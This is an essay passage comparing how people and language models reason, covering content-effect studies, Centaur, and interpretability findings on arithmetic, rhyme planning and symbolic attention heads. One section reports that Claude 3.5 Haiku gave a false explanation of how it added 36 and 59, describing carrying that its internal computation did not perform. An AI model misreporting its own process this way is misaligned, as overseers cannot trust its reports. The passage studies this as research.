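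Ormerod and Ross also doubt that insight is an especially accurate way of solving problems. A person who runs out of time or guesses in desperation has no aha, so her failure is counted as a failure of step-by-step thinking. And most laboratory puzzles let people see at once that an answer fits, which real problems seldom do. These points weaken comparisons between insight and step-by-step thinking, but some link between feeling and accuracy remains. Danek and Wiley gave no feedback and excluded attempts that ran out of time, and correct solutions still came with stronger ahas. Guesses may account for part of this difference, since they would usually be wrong and bring weak ahas.

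The charge of a fallacy defeats the inference from how invention feels to how it works, but the feeling still needs explaining. The warmth ratings show that a theory of invention would be wrong if it predicted a steady sense of progress on every problem. The feeling can also be useful evidence about an answer when the person knows the field. Hadamard wrote that he made many more errors than his students but always corrected them, because his calculations did not look as they should. Poincaré trusted his certainty enough to continue his conversation on the bus, but he still checked the result in Caen. He told his audience in 1908 that the same vivid certainty often deceived him, particularly about ideas that came to him in bed, and that he found this out only when he tried to write the proof.

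## Whether people and language models fail in the same way

Mistakes are often better evidence of how an idea came about than the inventor's feelings, which are a poor guide. As Marr noted, different procedures for the same task tend to fail in different ways. Critics of language models often cite cases where a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a detail that doesn't affect the logic. They conclude that the model was matching patterns all along and not reasoning.

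Language models and people both give answers that depend on details irrelevant to the problem, which psychologists call a content effect. A rule for adding works the same for stamps and shells, so an answer that changes when only the objects change looks like evidence that the rule isn't being used. But if content effects show that language models don't reason, they also show that people don't.

### Tests that changed irrelevant details

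In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. Nearly every model did worse on the new versions. They also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps of reasoning from their training data.

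Other versions of the test add one or two conditions to each problem. *Reason from Future* (2025) reports that a small Llama model did worse on these too, but the added conditions make the problems harder, so these versions don't test whether irrelevant details matter. The new numbers can also make problems harder, because GSM-Symbolic tends to use larger ones than the original problems. People find 384 + 297 harder than 47 + 38 as well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The larger numbers explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training.

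Newer models are also fairly good at ignoring irrelevant facts. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, we can normally conclude that Tweety flies, and learning that whales swim doesn't change that. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the newer and larger models generally got such cases right without seeing worked examples. Several of the best models did worse on some problems when given examples, which is hard to explain if they were simply applying a rule.

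*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, drew more attention. It tested models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Models that reason at length in writing solved the smaller puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the tower hardly helped.

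Alex Lawsen replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. He also found that models could write a short program that solves a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Lawsen later described his reply as a joke that contained errors, but his objection about the unsolvable puzzles is correct. Small error rates also add up over long answers, so a system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

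These objections don't explain every failure. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not a river crossing that needs 11 moves. The model may have done better on the tower because textbooks and websites discuss it far more often. But people's performance on this puzzle also depends on how it is presented. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people disguised versions of the tower, in which monsters pass globes to one another or change the globes' sizes. Some versions took about 16 times as long to solve as others with the same structure.

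### Content effects in people

The best-known example in people is Wason's card puzzle, in which most fail to choose the A and the 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

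The two puzzles appear to have the same logic, but they may involve different tasks. The police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, while someone checking the letters and numbers has to find out whether the rule is true. So people may do better on the police version partly because its question is clearer.

Belief bias is harder to explain this way, because the question stays the same. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. For example, "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive. This conclusion is valid but hard to believe. The same premises don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows this is true. The table shows how often people accepted each kind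 of conclusion.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

People accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones, so they were sensitive to the logic. But they accepted conclusions that were invalid but believable more often than ones that were valid but unbelievable. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models also reason better when the logical answer agrees with what the models have learned about the world.

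People sometimes misapply a rule they can state perfectly, as when they call 798 odd. Gary Lupyan reported in 2013 that people also took longer to judge that 798 is even, and that many of those who got it right still said it is "less even" than 400. A person who looked only at the last digit would have no reason to say this.

### Soup, stoves and cardinal directions

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for content effects in reasoning about everyday events. They wrote 433 short problems in which someone called Ali does something such as turning around or bumping a table. Each problem has a blank and two possible answers. In some, the blank is the outcome, and in others it is part of the situation that led to the outcome. They recruited people online and kept 142 after excluding those who rushed or failed attention checks. Each person answered 55 problems,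 so an average of about 18 people saw each one. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Expected answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | colder | 31% |
| The soup is on the … Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% |
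| Ali is behind the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon … | moves | 100% |
| Ali is in the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon … | doesn't move | 25% |

Overall, people chose the expected answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse when an action had no effect. For example, they were right 79% of the time when Ali's action didn't change the state of an object, and 92% when it did.

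The researchers gave the same problems to 46 language models, which tended to fail where people did. Google's Gemma 4 12B resembled people most closely. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy across the 22 combinations of problem type and position of the blank, but they matched less closely on individual problems.

In another set of 96 problems, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table, fewer than 1% said the stew would. Gemma's answers varied more with the object than people's did, and the correlation between Gemma's answers and people's was 0.40.

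To find out whether people had been careless, the researchers tested a second group and repeated problems that people had answered wrongly. Accuracy on the two attempts had a correlation of 0.60, and a wrong first answer went with a 3.84-fold increase in the likelihood of a wrong second one. People also defended their wrong answers in writing. However, according to the paper, people saw a problem again only if they had got it wrong, which would leave no correct first answers for comparison. The paper also gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. The stew problem is better evidence against guessing, since people who guessed would have been right about half the time.

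### Which attention heads made the models human-like

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the correct answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three that changed only the content, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". They patched each attention head's activity from a variant into the model's run on the original problem and measured how much the answer shifted. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if its effect depended mainly on changes to the correct answer, and content-sensitive if it depended mainly on changes to the content.

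Next they ablated more and more of the heads. Removing content-sensitive heads from Gemma quickly reduced its agreement with people. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing heads at random did. The average results across 15 models were similar. They conclude that pattern matching explains the models' human-like answers, though they don't deny that models and people can also form abstract models of the world.

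The ablations show that the models' resemblance to people depends on heads that carry content, but this is weaker support for pattern matching than it may seem, because a structured model also has to represent what fills its slots. Even if it applies a general rule about heat, some component has to record that the thing on the table is stew. In the set of 96 problems, only the object changes within each scenario, so only information about the object could explain why people do better with coffee than with stew. Content-sensitive heads were therefore likely to matter there under either account. On average across the 15 models, removing these heads also reduced accuracy more than removing the others did, so some of the lost agreement with people may have come from general damage to the models.

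### When a wrong answer is a sensible reading

The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant. If someone says that the stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, a listener will assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, so "warmer" is a sensible answer. Coffee on a table is probably already in a cup, ready to drink, so the stove seems less likely to be connected to it. On this reading, the change from coffee to stew is relevant because it changes what Ali is probably doing.

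A reader could reach these answers with a structured model of kitchens and of what people want, or by recalling typical scenes with stew in them, so we can't tell from the stew result which they used. Adding "The stew stays on the table" would help. If the gap between coffee and stew disappeared, people had been inferring something the text didn't state, and if it remained, it would be harder to call their answers sensible.

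Some of the expected answers are also doubtful. In one question, a bowling ball is close to Ali and he throws it. The researchers expected people to say that it is still close to him, but fewer than 10% did. A thrown bowling ball doesn't go far, but "far from" is not an unreasonable answer when the only alternative is "close to".

The errors on the direction problems are harder to excuse. If Milwaukee is east of Ali and he turns around, Milwaukee is still east of him, but only 33% of people said so. Nothing Ali might plausibly be doing would put the city to his west. Perhaps people treated "east" as though it meant "to the right" and so applied a good rule about turning to the wrong relation, much as Margolis thought people misread Wason's question.

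Studdiford and Lupyan's explanation is that a city suggests a map, with fixed directions, while a painting suggests a room, where left and right are more useful. People did do slightly better on cardinal directions with distant places (64%) than with nearby objects (58%). But the two groups contain different kinds of problem, including some about walking towards a city. The appendix has three closely matched pairs, in which Ali turns around and people say where the thing now is:

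| Original direction from Ali | Milwaukee | Box |
|---|---|---|
| North | 50% correct | 65% correct |
| East | 33% correct | 36% correct |
| South | 64% correct | 38% correct |

The averages are almost the same, 49% for Milwaukee and 46% for the box, and so few people answered each problem that chance could account for much of the variation. If paintings suggest rooms, people should also find left and right easier with nearby objects. According to the paper's discussion, they did, but its results show the opposite, with 67% correct for nearby objects and 75% for distant ones. People do make mistakes about directions, but the study gives little reason to think that the choice of landmark causes them.

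### Competence behind the errors

People who fail these problems may still have the ability to solve them. Chomsky distinguished such underlying ability, which he called competence, from performance, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often neglect this distinction. A person who loses her place in a long sum still knows how to add, and a model that reaches its output limit before listing 1,023 moves may still have the procedure for generating them.

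The soup problem seems to show such hidden competence. Only 31% of people said that soup on the table would get colder, but 95% worked out that soup which got colder must have been on the table. However, the second question is also easier because people associate stoves with warmth, so anyone can rule out "stove" and choose the only other answer. The directions problem doesn't show even this apparent competence. When told that Milwaukee was east of Ali after he turned around, only 18% of people correctly said that it had been east of him before.

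Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the same people can step back and see that they were wrong. A defender of structured models could say that people have a correct model of directions and failed to use it this time. But any mistake can be explained away like this, so to support the claim we need to identify what got in the way and show that people do better without it. For example, if people stop making the mistake when they draw a compass on paper, they probably knew the rule but had trouble keeping the directions in mind. If they still make it with the drawing in front of them, we have reason to doubt that they knew the rule.

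Models should be given the same test. The researchers told them to reply with only a word or phrase, which is like asking a person for a snap judgement. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, was right 90% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87%. Both did much better than people, and they resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes. However, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reason for longer about problems that people found harder, so some likeness remained.

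The results from the strongest models therefore don't support the claim that language models become more like us as they get better at reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned abstractions that suit the task, rather than switching from patterns to more abstract models, but they couldn't inspect the language models to find out. They didn't measure the mechanisms in people either, so their evidence about human thought comes entirely from people's answers and their resemblance to language models.

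### Whether the same answers come from the same mechanism

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a connection between people and language models than shared successes. Similarly, a teacher learns little about how two pupils worked if they give the same right answers in an exam, but she will suspect a common source if they give the same unusual wrong answers. The pupils may still not think alike, since one may have copied from the other. Language models learn from human writing, in which turning on a stove usually comes before something gets warm, so they could also reproduce the results of human thinking, mistakes included, by a different process.

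Centaur makes the problem especially clear, because its developers trained it to copy human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced the model in *Nature* in July 2025. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained a small number of extra parameters on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used in training, often better than psychologists' models of particular tasks. Its internal activity also became more similar to activity in human brains. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

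Wei Liu and Nai Ding objected in December 2025 that Centaur might not understand the tasks. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they tested it on four tasks after removing the instructions or telling it always to output the letter J. It still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. When only the record of choices remained, it outperformed those models on two of the four. It performed best with the original text. SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability To Think Like Humans?* compares this to a student who scores well by recognising patterns without understanding the material.

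Memorisation isn't the only explanation, because people often repeat their choices, and someone's earlier choices can help predict the next one even without any information about the task. Centaur's developers trained it to predict what participants did, so it isn't surprising that it didn't follow an order to write J. But the participants had relied on their instructions. A system that predicts their choices fairly well without those instructions must be using some information that they didn't need, so its success is not good evidence that it makes choices the way they do.

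In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it the "ascription fallacy" to infer from human-level behaviour that a machine works like a human mind, and then to explain its behaviour with theories about people. Different mechanisms can produce the same answers, just as aeroplanes and birds both fly. LAPITHS is their framework for judging such claims by how well a system's structure fits what is known about the mind, how many tasks the system covers, and how closely its performance matches people's.

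One test of the claim that Centaur is special used the two-step task. In a common version, a player chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. The player then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship goes to the planet it doesn't usually visit and the player gets treasure there. A player who just repeats what worked will choose the same ship again, while one with a model of where the ships usually go will choose the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. People's choices typically show a mixture of the two strategies.

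Da Pelo and colleagues gave language models other than Centaur a description of the task, without training them on people's choices. Some of these models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and models without such training also showed high similarity to human brain activity. So Centaur's training on human choices was not necessary for either result. We therefore can't tell from a good match alone which of several systems, if any, shares a mechanism with people. People may still work in the same way as some or all of these models, which are built similarly to one another.

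A better test would look for differences that the original comparison could have missed. In Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?*, a language researcher compares people and models to analogue and digital clocks, which show the same time although only one of them ticks. Puzzles with unfamiliar alphabets may reveal such a difference. If *abc* changes to *abd*, most people will change *ijk* to *ijl*, and they can solve similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found in 2024 that people generally coped with altered alphabets, while GPT models did worse with them than with the ordinary alphabet. The models also had trouble when a number was missing from an unusual position in a grid, which made little difference to people.

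Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models' difficulty might be with counting along an unfamiliar alphabet rather than with analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run programs, it did about as well as people. They are applying the competence defence to a machine, and they meet its condition by identifying the obstacle and removing it.

ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) describes a study that used caps to record people's brain activity while they solved puzzles about sequences such as AAABAAA. In 17 language models, the attention heads that most resembled the human recordings were not the ones that mattered most for solving the puzzles. The models could still solve them without the brain-like heads, but their accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed a different set. The brain-like heads seemed to help the models take in the sequence, for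 instance by picking out the odd letter, so a model can resemble a brain in how it reads a problem but not in how it finds the answer.

Evidence suggests that human reasoning doesn't depend on the brain's language machinery. SciTechDaily's *The Brain Can Reason Without Language, MIT Study Finds* reports that two people with severe language impairments after strokes could find hidden rules in lists of numbers and complete visual patterns as well as a comparison group. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the study, said in Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* that the field's best current guess is that much of human thought resembles pieces of computer code. She also said that separate brain mechanisms support reasoning about physical events, other people and abstract relations. The stroke cases show that people can still reason logically after losing language, but not whether they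 do so by applying rules or by judging similarity. A network trained only on text might also develop separate components for language and reasoning.

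## What has been found inside language models

Researchers often can't tell from a language model's answers alone which mechanism produced them, but they can also trace how the model reached an answer. Addition is a good first example because a model could do it by lookup, by combining rough clues or by carrying digits.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 9. The researchers drew a diagram of how the features affected one another, then tested it by changing features in the original model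 and checking whether the output changed as expected.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give the correct sum, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The diagram of this computation has no step that carries a 1.

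This procedure works if the estimate is within five of the true sum. A worse estimate would make the answer wrong by at least ten. A child who forgets to carry is also wrong by ten, but she answers 85, never 105. Errors in both directions would therefore be further evidence for the two paths.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. The model has memorised a table of one-digit sums, as many people have, but it applies the table in contexts that no stored list of questions could cover.

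Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are ones where the method worked. The second network imitates the first imperfectly, and the diagrams don't explain why attention heads move the information they do. Anthropic has not released the model's parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on it.

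### Heuristics and clocks

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models with public parameters, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range slightly more probable.

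Such neurons could together produce an exact answer. For example, if one boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 160, and a third boosts those ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. The problems a model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant heuristics. But the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

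Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of pattern by looking at the neurons, so they may have missed some that people don't easily recognise. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token. Carrying requires separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had found an exact procedure in much smaller transformers, trained only on modular addition, which is the arithmetic of clock faces. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the procedure:

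1. The network represents each number as an angle, using the angle's cosine and sine.
2. It computes the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. For angles *x* and *y*, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar formula gives the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer, with angle *z*, by cos(*x* + *y* − *z*). This is greatest when *z* points in the same direction as *x* + *y*.

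If each hour is 30°, then 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, but 3 scores nearly as high, at cos 30° = 0.87. The network widens the gap by repeating the calculation with several different angles per hour. If each hour is 150°, the answer 2 still scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both angles, the total for 2 is 2, the total for 3 is 0, and no other answer gets more than 1.

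At first these networks memorised the sums in their training data and failed on others. Much later they abruptly began to get new sums right, a change researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation procedure had been developing gradually all along, and that training then removed the memorised answers. The mathematicians at their blackboards also changed gradually before the change was obvious.

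Later studies found related procedures elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same use of trigonometry in a network that generates images of numbers. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns the problem into addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their places in this list, second and third, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. This matches the usual method, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same sums.

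Nikankin and colleagues doubted that results from such small networks apply to general language models. But in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models Nikankin and colleagues had studied, also add by rotating angles. The two accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 in effect detects a position on a 10-hour clock, while one that responds to a range of numbers detects size.

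### The model's account of its own arithmetic

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers checked which features had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths as before, so the explanation was false. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add from training that required only correct answers, so its explanation didn't have to match its method. Maier's participants, who didn't mention the swinging string, were similarly wrong about where their idea came from.

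What a model writes about its reasoning can still affect its answer if it writes the reasoning first. For example, if it writes out the carrying before it answers, those digits become part of its input.

A language model may be able to put only some of its internal activity into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something like the brain's "global workspace". According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part becomes widely available, so people can report it and reason with it deliberately.

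*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which measures how internal activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. It is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. If some activity tends to make "spider" more probable later on, the lens links it to that word. The researchers call the representations it finds the J-space, and report that it has all five properties they expect of a workspace.

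The model's ability to report this activity is weak evidence by itself, because the lens selects activity for its effect on words. The stronger claim is that the model also uses this activity for flexible reasoning. A workspace would determine which results the model can use and report, but those results could come from either pattern matching or rules. A workspace might also explain why the model gives a false account of how it adds, if the features for last digits lie outside the J-space. Researchers could check this by applying the lens to the addition problem.

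Anthropic invited outside comments, including one from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they note that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers and that the report changed partly in response. This scrutiny is valuable but closer to peer review than to replication. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public parameters, which shows that outsiders can use the lens but doesn't test most of the claims.

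### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for a line of verse before it starts the line, rather than only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

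To test whether this activity influenced the line or was only an expectation, the researchers changed it. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", although this spoiled the rhyme. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions in the carrot poem.

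The features therefore influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which justifies calling this planning in a modest sense. It also shows that a system trained to predict the next token can prepare for later ones. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

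A pattern matcher could plan this way too. In the poems a model learns from, the last word of a line usually fits the words before it, so a network that anticipates the last word will predict the others better. The experiment doesn't show whether the model finds "rabbit" by its similarity to earlier rhymes or by a general rule about sounds.

### Words and the roles they play

Some attention heads, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Zorbin Hale", the next time "Zorbin" appears, an induction head makes "Hale" more probable. In *Making sense of transformer success*, Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a mechanistic explanation of how models pick up patterns from their input without any change to their parameters. The head can copy a name that never appeared in training, but it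 relies on the same token coming up again.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the examples share a rule but no words. Given "cat, tree, cat; lamp, fish, lamp; shoe, moon", the next word should be "shoe", because the rule is ABA. In other problems the rule was ABB. Llama 3 70B got 95% of such problems right with randomly chosen tokens. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head at work:

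- *Symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each example. They mark the second "cat" as having the same role as the first word, whatever that word is.
- *Symbolic induction heads* use these roles to predict which role comes next.
- *Retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To show that the first two kinds of head carry roles, the researchers compared examples such as "cat, tree, cat" and "tree, cat, cat". Both end in "cat", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. Patching the heads' activity from an ABB problem into an ABA problem shifted the model's answer from "shoe" towards "moon". If the heads had carried only the word "cat", the patch would have made no difference. Ablating the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Ablating the least important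 heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when nearly all of them were ablated.

This looks much like the separation of roles from their fillers that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. But the separation is incomplete, because the first two kinds of head also carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain content effects in language models, and perhaps in people. Their task was simple, and they traced the mechanism only on problems the model got right.

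Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on similar problems in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Symbol abstraction heads appeared again, but the networks used a rotation like the one in the clock networks instead of the other two kinds of head. Webb also worked on the earlier study, so this one is a useful extension rather than an independent replication.

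Li and Webb measured how often changing the role inside a network made it give the answer required by the other rule. This almost never happened in networks trained on 200 examples, and always happened in those trained on 100,000. It also almost never happened when each token kept the same role throughout training, because the network could then learn which token went with which role and ignore the rule. Even networks with no attention heads developed signs of symbolic processing if their training data were varied enough. This fits Lake and Baroni's finding that training a network on many small grammars taught it to generalise.

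Lindsey and colleagues found a similar separation of parts when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation, the word or the language while leaving the other two alone. For example, activating synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in French. But they had to activate these features at about six times their normal strength, so the parts may be less separate in ordinary use.

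### Testing a proposed procedure

The claim in all these studies is that a network carries out some simpler procedure. Researchers can test such claims with causal abstraction, which extends Woodward's test for causes to the steps of a procedure. They patch the activity that is supposed to carry an intermediate value and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the procedure.

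Suppose a network correctly answers (4 + 5) × 3 = 27 and (2 + 6) × 10 = 80. We think that some of its activity carries the sum in brackets, which is 9 in the first problem and 8 in the second. We run the first problem and replace this activity with the activity from the second. Different ideas about what it carries predict different answers:

| What the activity carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
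| The sum in brackets | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| The first number times the last | 2 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 35 |
| The final answer | 80 |

If the network answers 24, and does equally well on many other swaps, we have good evidence that it adds first and then multiplies. Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment with words. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

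### Can any procedure fit any network?

In a large network, an intermediate value may be spread over thousands of neurons. To find and swap it, researchers often need a translation between the network's activity and the values in the proposed procedure, which they usually train to make the swaps work. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, almost any procedure for a task will fit any network that performs it.

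The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, so the activity identifies the input. A complicated enough translation can recover the input, compute what the procedure would do, and set the activity to whatever makes the network give the required answer. The translation is then carrying out the procedure that we attributed to the network.

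Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple procedure for this task is to find the repeated name and answer with the other one. By training a complicated translation, they made this procedure fit language models perfectly, even models whose parameters were still random and which could not do the task.

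The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about ordinary objects in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds, and a program alternates between states A and B. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has run the program. Putnam argued that, with suitable labels, any ordinary object implements any such program. If he was right, we learn nothing about a brain or a network by saying that it computes something.

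Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also do the right thing in situations that don't arise. A cash register, for example, would have shown a different total if the customer had bought something else. Putnam labelled the rock's states without specifying what the rock would have done if it had been in a different state. Causal abstraction includes Chalmers's requirement, because swapping a value tests what would happen if that value were different. But Sutter and colleagues showed that the requirement isn't enough if the translation is unrestricted.

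We could allow only linear translations, which are weighted sums of the network's activity. In the experiment with names, linear translations fitted a model better as it learned the task, which is what we would want. However, networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, which linear translations would miss. Another option is to prefer simpler translations, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

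Researchers can also test a translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained one on some names and tested it on others, it did badly, as we would expect if it had memorised what to do with the names it was trained on. I think requiring a translation to work on new cases is the most useful restriction, but in other experiments their complicated translations did work on new test items. Researchers should therefore also try the same method on an untrained network. If it fits the untrained network equally well, the fit is not evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

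This problem affects the main findings about language models less than it might seem to. Yang and colleagues moved the activity of whole attention heads from one problem to another without translating it. Li and Webb's intervention only subtracts one average pattern of activity and adds another. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, but they trained it to imitate the model's neurons in general, not to make a particular procedure fit. Several procedures may still fit the same data, so a successful swap supports a procedure without ruling out every alternative.

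### Lookup, heuristics and general procedures

To decide whether a mechanism is pattern matching, we can ask what it would do with a case it hasn't met before. By this standard, the findings differ:

| Finding | Closest description |
|---|---|
| Clock networks early in training | Lookup, which fails on new sums |
| Last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition | Lookup of small facts, inside a procedure that handles new sums |
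| Arithmetic in Llama 3 | Heuristics, which handle many new problems but unevenly |
| Clock networks after long training | A general procedure for every pair of numbers on the clock |
| ABA and ABB rules in Llama 3 70B | Close to a general procedure, with traces of the particular words |

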